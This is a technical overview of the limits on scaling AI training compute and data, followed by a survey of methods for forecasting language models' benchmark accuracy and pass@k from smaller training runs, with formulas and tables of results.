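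Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run of length L has to start L years before that date, with the chips and methods available at the time. If these improve at a continuous rate g, the useful work done by the deadline is proportional to

L × e^(−gL),

which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's central estimates are that training methods improve threefold a year and that chips improve 1.35-fold for the same money. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 per year, and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months.

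On the current trend, runs will reach this limit around May 2027 (90 per cent interval: August 2025 to September 2029). The argument depends on the assumption that a developer can't adopt new methods partway through a run. If runs then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, annual growth in compute will fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold.

Developers can compensate for limits on training duration by adding chips faster or by spreading a run over several sites. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that Google used several sites to train Gemini 2.5 Pro, as did OpenAI for GPT-4.5.

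### Power, chips and money

Adding chips faster requires more power and buildings. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so decisions made in 2026 largely determine what hardware developers can train on in 2028. The largest known site, Colossus II, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could deliver about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOPs in 100 days, ten times the total used to train Grok 4. Meta's Hyperion site should have more than twice Colossus II's capacity by January 2028.

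But a developer can rarely give all its chips to one run. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ FLOPs would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more. Josh You said that tying up about half the company's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed them for experiments and for answering users.

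Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's data centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Its chips also improved, so its computing power grew about fourfold a year. The world's stock of AI chips grew only threefold in 2025, so OpenAI's share increased, and Anthropic's probably did too. Together, the two companies had 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

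The two companies' computing power can't grow faster than the world's indefinitely. If they start with 20 per cent of the total and grow fourfold a year while the total grows threefold, they will have about 80 per cent within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as chip production. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres is already close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require it to more than double every year. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI sped up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise the growth in compute will slow, although it needn't stop.

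### The stock of text and the value of repeating it

The supply of human-written text is a separate limit, because spending more on training doesn't increase it. In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that public human-written text amounts to about 300 trillion usable tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate discounts low-quality text and allows for training on good text several times. They expected developers to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032.

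The Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a rough estimate of the demand for data. A compute-optimal run of C FLOPs uses D = √(20C/6) tokens, which is 41 trillion for Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. If compute grows fivefold a year, D grows by √5, or 2.2-fold, and passes 300 trillion around the end of 2027. The ends of the interval would be reached in about mid-2026 and mid-2029. Developers who overtrain will get there sooner. At 100 tokens per parameter, each of these dates comes a year earlier.

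How much repetition helps is an older question. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on limited sets of text, going over the same text several times. They described the results by replacing D in the Chinchilla formula with a smaller, effective number of tokens:

D_eff = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of times the model repeats them after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15.4. With four passes (R = 3), the effective amount of text is 3.7 times U, so the repeated text is nearly as useful as new text. The effective amount rises to 10.6 times U with sixteen passes and 15.2 times U with forty. It never exceeds 16.4 times U, however many passes the model makes.

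The formula comes from small models and predicts loss, so it may not hold for models a hundred times larger or for reasoning. Repetition may be a worse choice now than it was in 2023, because developers can have a model rewrite the text instead. When Moonshot tested this for Kimi K2, a model trained on ten passes over the original text scored about 24 per cent on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while one trained on a single pass over ten rewritten versions scored about 29 per cent. SimpleQA tests recall, so the result doesn't show whether rewriting helps a model to reason. Alibaba used its earlier models to generate trillions of Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens. Generated text lets token counts keep rising after human text runs short, but it makes them a poorer measure of how much new information a model is trained on.

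### The shift to post-training

Until GPT-5, OpenAI used around 100 times more training compute for each new whole-number GPT. GPT-5, released in 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which came out only months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a change in what post-training could achieve.

Until about September 2024, most developers used roughly 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New post-training methods then appeared for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. With these methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost very little because the starting amount was small. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods would let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold and still get the same performance.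 In its hypothetical example, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of older post-training performs about as well as one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training. The tenfold estimate is rough, since it rests on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose not to apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 because they needed many experiments and a lot of specially made training problems, both of which take longer with a large model. Under pressure from competitors, OpenAI instead pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model. This is an inference from outside the company, but it fits what other developers did. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. The largest training runs kept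 growing fivefold a year, but they didn't always produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its rivals.

The savings from scaling post-training instead of pre-training were bound to shrink as post-training grew. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that started at 1 per cent of pre-training compute would match it after eight months. From then on, tripling post-training takes about as much extra compute as tripling pre-training. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

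The prediction seems to have been right. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips, each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, and calls it the company's largest run. Even the upper estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute, 3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs, is only about 150 times GPT-4's, whereas two whole-number generations would once have meant a 10,000-fold increase.

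The share of Astra's compute that went into pre-training is unknown. OpenAI credits pre-training, reinforcement learning (training on rewards) and alignment work, but does not say how it divided the compute among them. The split is also getting harder to define. Epoch AI points out that when a large model writes training text for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the larger model's training should count towards the smaller model's total.

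## Predicting benchmark accuracy from smaller training runs

To estimate a large model's score before training it, a developer can train a series of much smaller models, fit a curve to their scores and extend the curve. Researchers test the method by leaving their largest models out of the fit and comparing the forecast with those models' actual scores.

All the models in such a series have the same architecture, tokenizer, mix of training text and rules for setting the learning rate and batch size. Only the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D change, so if the larger models score better, scale is the cause.

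Accuracy is harder to extrapolate than loss. Loss falls steadily as models grow, but accuracy on a hard test stays at chance, then climbs, then levels off near 100 per cent. Results from small models alone may cover only the first flat part, which can't be used to predict where the climb begins.

### Predicting the loss first

Until 2025 most researchers dealt with this problem by first predicting a loss from the model's scale, then converting the loss into accuracy. Predicting the loss first helps because it can improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1 per cent to the right answer to a question and 5 per cent to a wrong one. If a larger model assigns 3 per cent to the right answer and still 5 per cent to the wrong one, it also gets the question wrong, but its loss on the right answer is 1.1 nats lower.

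Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used three collections of web text and between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter. For the first stage they rewrote the Chinchilla formula in terms of compute C and the tokens-per-parameter ratio M = D/N. Since C = 6ND, N equals √(C/6M) and D equals √(CM/6). If the exponents α and β are equal, the formula becomes

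L = E + (aM^η + bM^(−η)) × C^(−η), with η = α/2.

At any fixed ratio M, the part of the loss above E is therefore a power law in compute. Overtraining changes the factor in front but not the exponent. For the second stage they used

Err = ε − k × e^(−γL),

where Err is the share of wrong answers averaged over 17 tasks, L is the loss on a standard set of web text, and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. A very weak model has an error close to ε, and the error falls faster and faster as the loss improves.

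They fitted both formulas to small runs that used 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs in total, then predicted the average error of a model whose training took 20 times as much compute, with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens. For the version trained on RedPajama, one of the three text collections, the forecast was within 0.05 per cent of the true error rate. For the versions trained on the other two, it was off by 0.14 and 2.9 per cent. The RedPajama forecast was so close partly by luck, since its error rose to 10.6 per cent when they left the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, out of the fit.

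Forecasts for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description, the predicted error rate was off by 26, 80 or 82 per cent, depending on the training text. On the easier part of ARC, it was off by 5 to 29 per cent. The forecast of the average was accurate because errors on different tasks cancelled. The 17 tasks were also fairly easy, since Gadre and colleagues kept only those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters beat chance by 10 points or more. Most test common sense, reading or recall. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) later found that only 39 per cent of the tasks in the Gadre study scale predictably.

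### The Llama 3 forecast

Meta forecast Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy on ARC Challenge in two stages, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The company trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² FLOPs, and kept the best model size at each budget. In the first stage, it fitted a straight line relating compute to the loss on the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length. In the second, it fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, relating that loss to accuracy.

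The flagship used 3,800 times as much compute as the largest of these runs, and the forecast was only slightly too low. But Meta also used the older Llama 2 models to fit the second stage. The largest of them used about 8 × 10²³ FLOPs, so the sigmoid already covered models much stronger than the small runs. Combining the two families assumes that a given loss corresponds to the same accuracy in both, although Llama 2 had a different tokenizer and different training text. The forecast was also fairly easy, because the 405B model scored 96.9 per cent on ARC Challenge after post-training, and near the top of a sigmoid even a sizeable error in the loss barely changes the accuracy.

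### Model ladders

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried to predict larger models' accuracy on individual tasks from a "ladder" of 16 small models. The ladder had four model sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and each size was trained on 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. The targets were two overtrained models from the open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. Training the ladder took less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train the two targets.

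For each task, the first stage was the Chinchilla formula in N and D, applied to the loss on the correct answer instead of the loss on ordinary text. The second stage was

accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b,

where L is the predicted loss and a, b, k and L₀ are fitted constants. With k negative, accuracy rises as the loss falls. Sixteen models are too few to pin down four constants on a noisy curve, so Bhagia and colleagues also used checkpoints, copies of each model saved during training. That gave them about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy per task. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy, to keep the curve sensible on tasks that the small models could hardly do.

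The forecasts for both targets were within 2 percentage points on four of the eight tasks: MMLU, HellaSwag and two tests of common sense, PIQA and Social IQa. Across all eight tasks, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. The table shows where the errors came from for the 7-billion-parameter model, with each figure given as a percentage of the true value. It also includes Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Bhagia and colleagues left Winogrande out of their eight tasks because its results were too noisy.

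| Task | Error in the predicted loss | Error in accuracy when given the true loss | Error with both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| MMLU | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3 | 4.5 | 9.4 |
| ARC Challenge | 7.0 | 7.6 | 16.9 |
| Winogrande | 4.5 | 23.7 | 8.9 |

On ARC Challenge, the errors from the two stages were in the same direction, so the forecast's error was larger than the error from either stage alone. On Winogrande, the two errors partly cancelled.

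Noise explains some of the failures. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the loss on each task varied over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model. Tasks whose loss varied more had larger errors in the second stage, with a correlation of 0.82. A developer can make this check before training the target model. Using the loss on general web text instead of the loss on the answers cut the prediction error for the 7B model on ARC Challenge from 16.9 to 1.4 per cent, but raised it for the 13B model on MMLU from 0.7 to 5.0 per cent. A developer wouldn't know in advance which loss to choose.

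The ladder works only when the program computes the probability of each answer's full text and picks the most likely one. Models learn to answer by naming option A, B, C or D only at several billion parameters, so the ladder models were too small to give a useful trend for that format.

Bhagia and colleagues also tried to predict accuracy from N and D in a single step, but their predictions were off by more than 30 points on average. This seemed to show conclusively that predicting in two stages works better.

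### Predicting accuracy directly

A year later, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple reached the opposite conclusion in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025). They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. The training data was 75 per cent general web text, 15 per cent code and 10 per cent worked mathematics.

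Their law has two constants per benchmark:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are positive constants. For multiple-choice tests, Q is first corrected for chance:

Q = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

A model that guesses therefore has Q = 0 and a perfect one has Q = 1. Krajewski and colleagues estimated the chance score by averaging the scores of ten tiny models, each trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs, rather than assuming it was exactly 25 per cent on a four-option test.

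The formula for −log Q is much like older scaling laws for the loss, except that it has no irreducible term. It therefore predicts that with unlimited compute, −log Q goes to zero and accuracy to 100 per cent. That can't be quite right for a benchmark whose answer key contains errors, so the paper also gives a version with a lower maximum accuracy.

As a made-up example, suppose Q is 0.40 at 10²¹ FLOPs and 0.55 at 10²². Then −log Q (using natural logarithms) falls from 0.916 to 0.598. Ten times the compute has divided it by 1.53, so 10^α = 1.53 and α is about 0.185. Under the law, the next tenfold increase divides it by 1.53 again, giving 0.390, so Q at 10²³ is e^(−0.390), or about 0.68. On a four-option test, these three values of Q correspond to raw accuracies of 55, 66 and 76 per cent.

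| Compute (FLOPs) | −log Q | Q | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.15 | 0.12 | – |
| 10²⁰ | 1.40 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 10²¹ | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 10²² | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| 10²³ | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.10 |

A steady power law in −log Q gives an S-shaped curve when accuracy is plotted against the logarithm of compute. The slope of Q is proportional to Q × (−log Q), which is greatest when −log Q = 1, so the curve is steepest at Q = 1/e, or about 0.37, for every benchmark. The constants A and α only set where the rise happens and how gradual it is. Having only two constants to fit helps with extrapolation because the curve can't follow noise in the small runs, but it will be wrong for any benchmark whose real curve has a different shape.

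### How well the direct law predicted

To test the law, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to runs of between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, all with 20 tokens per parameter. They dropped runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, then predicted the accuracy of runs with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest fitted run. For comparison, they fitted a broken neural scaling law, a more flexible formula with six constants that lets the trend change slope once. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

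| Benchmark | Kind of question | Direct law | Broken law |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | school science | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| ARC Challenge | harder school science | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| SciQ | science exams | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | physical common sense | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | sensible continuations | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Winogrande | pronouns | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| WebQS | facts | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| TriviaQA | facts | 2.6 | 4.2 |
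| LAMBADA | last word of a passage | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | mathematical word problems | 5.6 | 8.1 |
| HumanEval | short programs | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| LBPP | harder short programs | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Average | | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The two formulas perform similarly, with each doing better on six benchmarks, so the evidence for this particular shape is modest. The more important finding is that either formula can predict accuracy to within about 2 to 3 points without using the loss.

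GSM8K, the clearest test of multi-step reasoning among the benchmarks, had the largest absolute error under both laws. The absolute error on LBPP was small, but the models solved only about a tenth of its problems, so the direct law's error was 13 per cent of the true score, the highest share for any benchmark.

The law in C alone can't separate the effect of parameters from that of data, because at 20 tokens per parameter the two always grow together. Krajewski and colleagues therefore trained models at four other ratios and fitted

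−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β.

This is the Chinchilla formula without its constant term, E, and it also covers overtrained models. They left out of the fit every run above 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and every run at 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio. The average error was 0.9 points on the runs in the fit and 1.8 points on the runs left out. They also extended the compute law to repeated attempts at coding problems.

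### Do two stages compound errors?

Krajewski and colleagues then ran the two-stage method on their own models, with the same cut-off at 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. It missed by 4.7 points on average with a sigmoid in the second stage and by 4.4 with a straight line, against 1.5 for the direct law. (The direct law's error is 2.0 in their other comparison, although both averages are supposed to cover all the benchmarks.)

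They attribute this to compounding errors. The first stage gets the loss slightly wrong, and the second stage magnifies that error wherever the curve relating loss to accuracy is steep. For example, if accuracy rises by 2 points for every 0.01 drop in loss, a loss forecast that is off by 0.03 puts the accuracy forecast off by 6 points, before counting any error in the curve itself.

The ARC Challenge row in Bhagia and colleagues' results shows that the mechanism is real, but it may not be the whole explanation. Krajewski and colleagues argue that two-stage curves often fit the small runs better than direct laws do but extrapolate worse, and they show such a case on ARC Challenge. On average, though, their two-stage curves also fitted the small runs worse. So part of the problem may be a poor choice of curves rather than the use of two stages.

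The conflict with Bhagia and colleagues' 30-point miss is also smaller than it seems, because they extrapolated much further. Their targets used about 80 and 200 times as much compute as the largest model on their ladder, while Krajewski and colleagues' targets used at most 6.7 times as much as the largest model in their fit. The direct method therefore beat the two-stage method over a short extrapolation, from a fit that included larger models. Bhagia and colleagues' two-stage forecasts had about the same average error over the longer extrapolation as Krajewski and colleagues' had over the shorter one, though on different benchmarks.

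Any extrapolation magnifies some errors, even with a single stage. Taking logarithms twice turns the direct law into a straight line, log(−log Q) = log A − α log C. When a researcher fits a straight line by least squares, the forecast is a weighted sum of the measurements, and *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) derives the weights for scaling laws of this kind. With K runs, the weight of run j is

1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū) / Σ(u_i − ū)²,

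where u is the logarithm of each run's scale, ū is the average over the runs and u* is the target. Take five evenly spaced runs and a target two steps beyond the last. The weights are −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. An error in the largest run carries over in full, while the same error in the middle run has a fifth of the effect. This helps to explain why Gadre and colleagues' forecast got so much worse without one model, and it suggests that developers should repeat the runs at the ends of the range first.

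Two-stage forecasts remain in use. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) builds on Meta's version, and a run with eight times the compute of the largest run used to fit the curves matched their predictions for both the loss on the answers and an average benchmark score. Hu and colleagues replace the fixed second-stage curve with a neural network, trained on published checkpoints to predict a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0 per cent, against 3.6 per cent for a sigmoid-type law. The network requires some of a model's earlier scores as input, so its task differs slightly from forecasting before training starts.

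### When the small models score almost nothing

Krajewski and colleagues could forecast GSM8K because many of their small models already solved some of the problems. The Delphi models, an open series from the Marin project, are a harder test. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the original suite as 81 small runs of up to 3.64 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and seven larger ones for checking forecasts. The largest model has 25 billion parameters and was trained with 10²³ FLOPs. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the web page for one of the small models, reports that a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2 per cent of the largest model's loss, with 300 times less compute.

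The largest model's score on GSM8K was much harder to predict. It solved 25.9 per cent of the problems, but every model trained with less than 10²² FLOPs solved 2 per cent or less. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, fitted an ordinary sigmoid to the models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, and the forecast was 13 points too low. Adding models up to 10²² FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points.

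Predicting the loss first, and then accuracy from the loss, didn't help. When they fitted both stages on the small models, the forecast was roughly zero at every scale because those models all scored near zero. They then added eleven stronger models from other developers to the second stage, as Marin had done in its own benchmark forecasts. This determined the shape of the sigmoid, but small errors in the predicted loss still caused large errors in the predicted accuracy because the target was near the steepest part of the curve. A developer training the strongest model in the world couldn't use this method, because there would be no stronger models to complete the curve.

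Their own solution was to make the test easier by adjustable amounts. In one version, the model sees the first part of a worked solution. In another, it sees the whole solution with some of the words hidden. In a third, a stronger model given the solution influences the choice of each token. With enough help even weak models solve some problems, and their scores rise smoothly with the amount of help H. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted one sigmoid to all the scores, in which accuracy depends on

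β₁ × log C + β₂ × H + β₃,

with a floor for the weakest models and a ceiling for the strongest. A little more help then has the same effect as a fixed multiple of compute. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test.

With the stronger model as helper, a fit to models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, a thousandth of the largest model's compute, predicted that model's GSM8K score within 3 points. The method needs careful measurement, because the average error over nine such forecasts was 3.3 points when most of the small models were trained three times with different random starting values, but 10.2 points when each was trained once. It also needs a correct worked solution to every problem.

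Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried making the test easier by giving models the right answer with probability H. A model that never solves a problem by itself then scores exactly H, however close it was to solving one, so the extra scores don't help distinguish between such models. A partial solution works because a better model can do more with it.

### How far the results carry over

These experiments are good evidence that more compute causes higher scores within one training recipe, but much weaker evidence of what the same compute would achieve with other training text. Krajewski and colleagues repeated their experiment with 44 budgets on C4, a collection of filtered web pages. The same formula, with new constants, fitted eight of the benchmarks well, but the models stayed at chance on mathematics and code. Increasing compute, up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, did not make up for the material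 missing from C4.

Accuracy on GSM8K depends heavily on the training recipe. The absolute and relative errors that Krajewski and colleagues report imply that their held-out models, trained with at most 4 × 10²² FLOPs, solved roughly 58 per cent of the problems. The largest Delphi model, trained with 10²³ FLOPs, solved 26 per cent. Differences in prompts and grading may account for part of the gap, but a large part is probably due to Krajewski and colleagues' training text, a tenth of which was worked mathematics. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) presents a law that takes the data mix as an input and converts the predicted losses into scores on 14 benchmarks. Fitting the law requires training small models on a sample of mixes, with a separate run for each mix, but the law can then predict scores for mixes outside the sample.

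The evidence on post-trained models is also limited. Gadre, Bhagia and Krajewski and their colleagues all tested base models. Van Adrichem and colleagues included families of post-trained models and measured scale by parameter count. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would solve nearly every problem on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, but it solved 12 per cent. Averaging the forecasts from two kinds of hint reduced the error to 3 percentage points. However, released families don't follow a single recipe as strictly as a purpose-built series does, so it is hard to tell how much of any error comes from the method.

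The models are also small by current standards. Krajewski and colleagues' largest run used about a thousandth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B and less than a ten-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Extending the made-up example above to Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs gives a Q of 0.92. Such a forecast has little practical value, because scores have little room left to improve and errors in the benchmark's answer key start to matter. Developers of the largest models need forecasts for much harder tests, on which small models score close to zero and so provide almost no useful data for an ordinary fit.

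## Predicting success when the model writes out its solution

A multiple-choice score depends partly on the probability that a model gives to the wrong options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, therefore studied how the probabilities of right and wrong options change together as compute grows. GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval require the model to write its own solution, so there are no wrong options to account for, and a single random guess is almost never right. But a model can succeed too rarely for a test to detect. If it solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts on average, there is a 99 per cent chance that 1,000 attempts will include no success, giving it the same score as a model that can never solve the problem.

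### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early forecast of this kind. The company extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, using the law

average of −log p = a / C^b,

where p is the probability of solving a given HumanEval problem, C is training compute, and a and b are fitted constants. It registered the predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began.

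If a small model never solves a problem, its measured p is zero and −log p is infinite. OpenAI therefore fitted the law only to problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in many samples. It set aside the 15 hardest of HumanEval's 164 problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published chart covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI reports that the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

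The hardest problems dominate the average of −log p. Suppose a model solves one problem 90 per cent of the time and another 0.1 per cent of the time. Its average success rate is 45 per cent, but its average −log p is 3.5, which corresponds to a success rate of 3 per cent. Leaving out some of the hardest problems therefore changes the average of −log p a great deal.

A registered forecast across a thousandfold increase in compute is strong evidence that success at coding can follow a smooth law. But outsiders can't repeat the test because OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size or training method. OpenAI also left out the problems that would have been hardest to forecast.

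### PassUntil

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tries to measure rare successes by sampling for longer. Its method, PassUntil, has the model attempt each problem until it has succeeded r times, where r is 1 or 2, with a limit of about 100,000 attempts. It estimates the probability of success as r divided by the number of attempts. Most of the computation therefore goes to the hard problems. With so few successes, the estimate is rough and tends to be too high. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, the estimate averages about 7 in 1,000 with r = 1 and 2 in 1,000 with r = 2. The bias matters less for testing forecasts, since the larger model's score has a similar bias.

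Their scaling law starts from the loss on each token. The probability of writing a particular solution is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a solution of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.6 per cent if each token has 95 per cent, and 37 per cent if each has 99. If the loss on every token falls as a power of the parameter count N, the losses add up to

p = e^(−c/N^α),

where c and α are fitted constants. This is the same shape as OpenAI's law, with parameters in place of compute. The derivation assumes that one correct solution is much more likely than the others, and that the loss on all its tokens falls at the same rate, towards zero.

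Hu, Liu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on code mixed with other text. They predicted the largest model's score from the smaller models' results, using either one curve for the whole test or a separate curve for each problem. For problems that the small models almost never solved, they estimated the success rate from the loss on a reference solution. The table gives success rates in per cent. Date Understanding and Emoji Movie are BIG-Bench tasks. In Emoji Movie, the model has to name a film from a row of emoji.

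| Test | Actual | Predicted, one curve | Predicted, curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.99 | 6.55 | 5.99 |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28 | 5.19 | 4.40 |
| Date Understanding, second series | 0.346 | 0.377 | 0.352 |
| Emoji Movie, second series | 0.261 | 0.238 | 0.311 |

The first HumanEval forecast was off by only 0.05 per cent of the true value, while the Emoji Movie forecast was 19 per cent too high. Both were short extrapolations, because at 20 tokens per parameter the 2.4-billion-parameter model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the next largest, which had 1.5 billion. The PassUntil results are therefore stronger evidence that small models' rare successes can be measured than that they can be used to forecast the performance of much larger models.

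The law also failed on some tasks. In eight small tests, the model had to pick up an unnatural pattern from a few examples. On five, success improved increasingly faster than the law predicted as models grew. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

Hu, Liu and colleagues proved that if each step of a solution follows the law, multi-step reasoning would make improvement slow down rather than accelerate. The easy steps improve quickly at first, and then the hardest step limits the whole solution. The researchers suggest that the acceleration occurs because larger models solve the task by a different internal mechanism. A formula based on two mechanisms fits the curves better, but this is weak evidence because the formula also has more constants.

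### What changes with more attempts

PassUntil and the GPT-4 forecast estimate the chance of success in one attempt. Researchers can also forecast pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and this score can vary greatly with k. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested Pythia, an open family of models, on 128 problems from MATH. The 160-million-parameter version solved 0.27 per cent with one attempt and 57 per cent with 10,000.

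Some of this gain is probably luck. The grading program checks only the final answer, which in MATH is often a small whole number. A model that wrote whole numbers from 1 to 100 at random would almost certainly hit any answer in that range within 10,000 attempts. So the chance level, negligible for one attempt, can matter again at large k. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, no Pythia model solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts. This may be because programs that pass a set of tests are much harder to write by luck, although Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training text contained too little code.

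A high pass@k is also of little use without a way to find the correct attempt. For a post-trained Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, pass@k on MATH rose from 82.9 per cent at 100 attempts to 98.4 per cent at 10,000. When a majority vote or a second model chose the final answer, the best accuracy rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. Formal proofs and code with good tests don't have this problem, because a program can check every attempt.

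Success rates differ greatly between problems, which the average doesn't show. If the small Pythia model had had a 0.27 per cent chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would have solved virtually all of them within 10,000 attempts, but it missed 43 per cent. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains why such differences make the average failure rate fall slowly. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of failing all k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. With p = 0.5, it is 0.1 per cent after ten attempts. But if p is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the problems, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or 9 per cent after ten attempts and 1 per cent after a hundred. The average falls more slowly because the problems that remain unsolved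 are increasingly those with a tiny p.

They proved a general version of this result. For large k, −log(pass@k) falls in proportion to k^(−b) if the number of problems with success probability near p is proportional to p^(b−1) for small p. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. The Pythia results on MATH fit this pattern.

A forecast of pass@k therefore depends on problems that a model may never have solved. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tested forecasts made from 10 to 1,000 samples against results from 10,000 samples per problem. Straight lines fitted on logarithmic axes did particularly poorly and often predicted pass rates above 100 per cent. An older method that fits a distribution of success probabilities consistently underestimated pass@k at large k. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) calculates pass@k from estimates of each question's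 difficulty and each model's ability, so the estimates can carry over to other question sets that measure the same ability.

### Three laws for pass@k

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, combined the two lines of work by studying how pass@k changes with both k and the scale of pre-training. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on up to 300 billion tokens, and took eight checkpoints at each size. Each checkpoint attempted 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH. They planned to draw at least 16,384 samples per problem, then continue until the model had solved it ten times or reached 32,768 samples.

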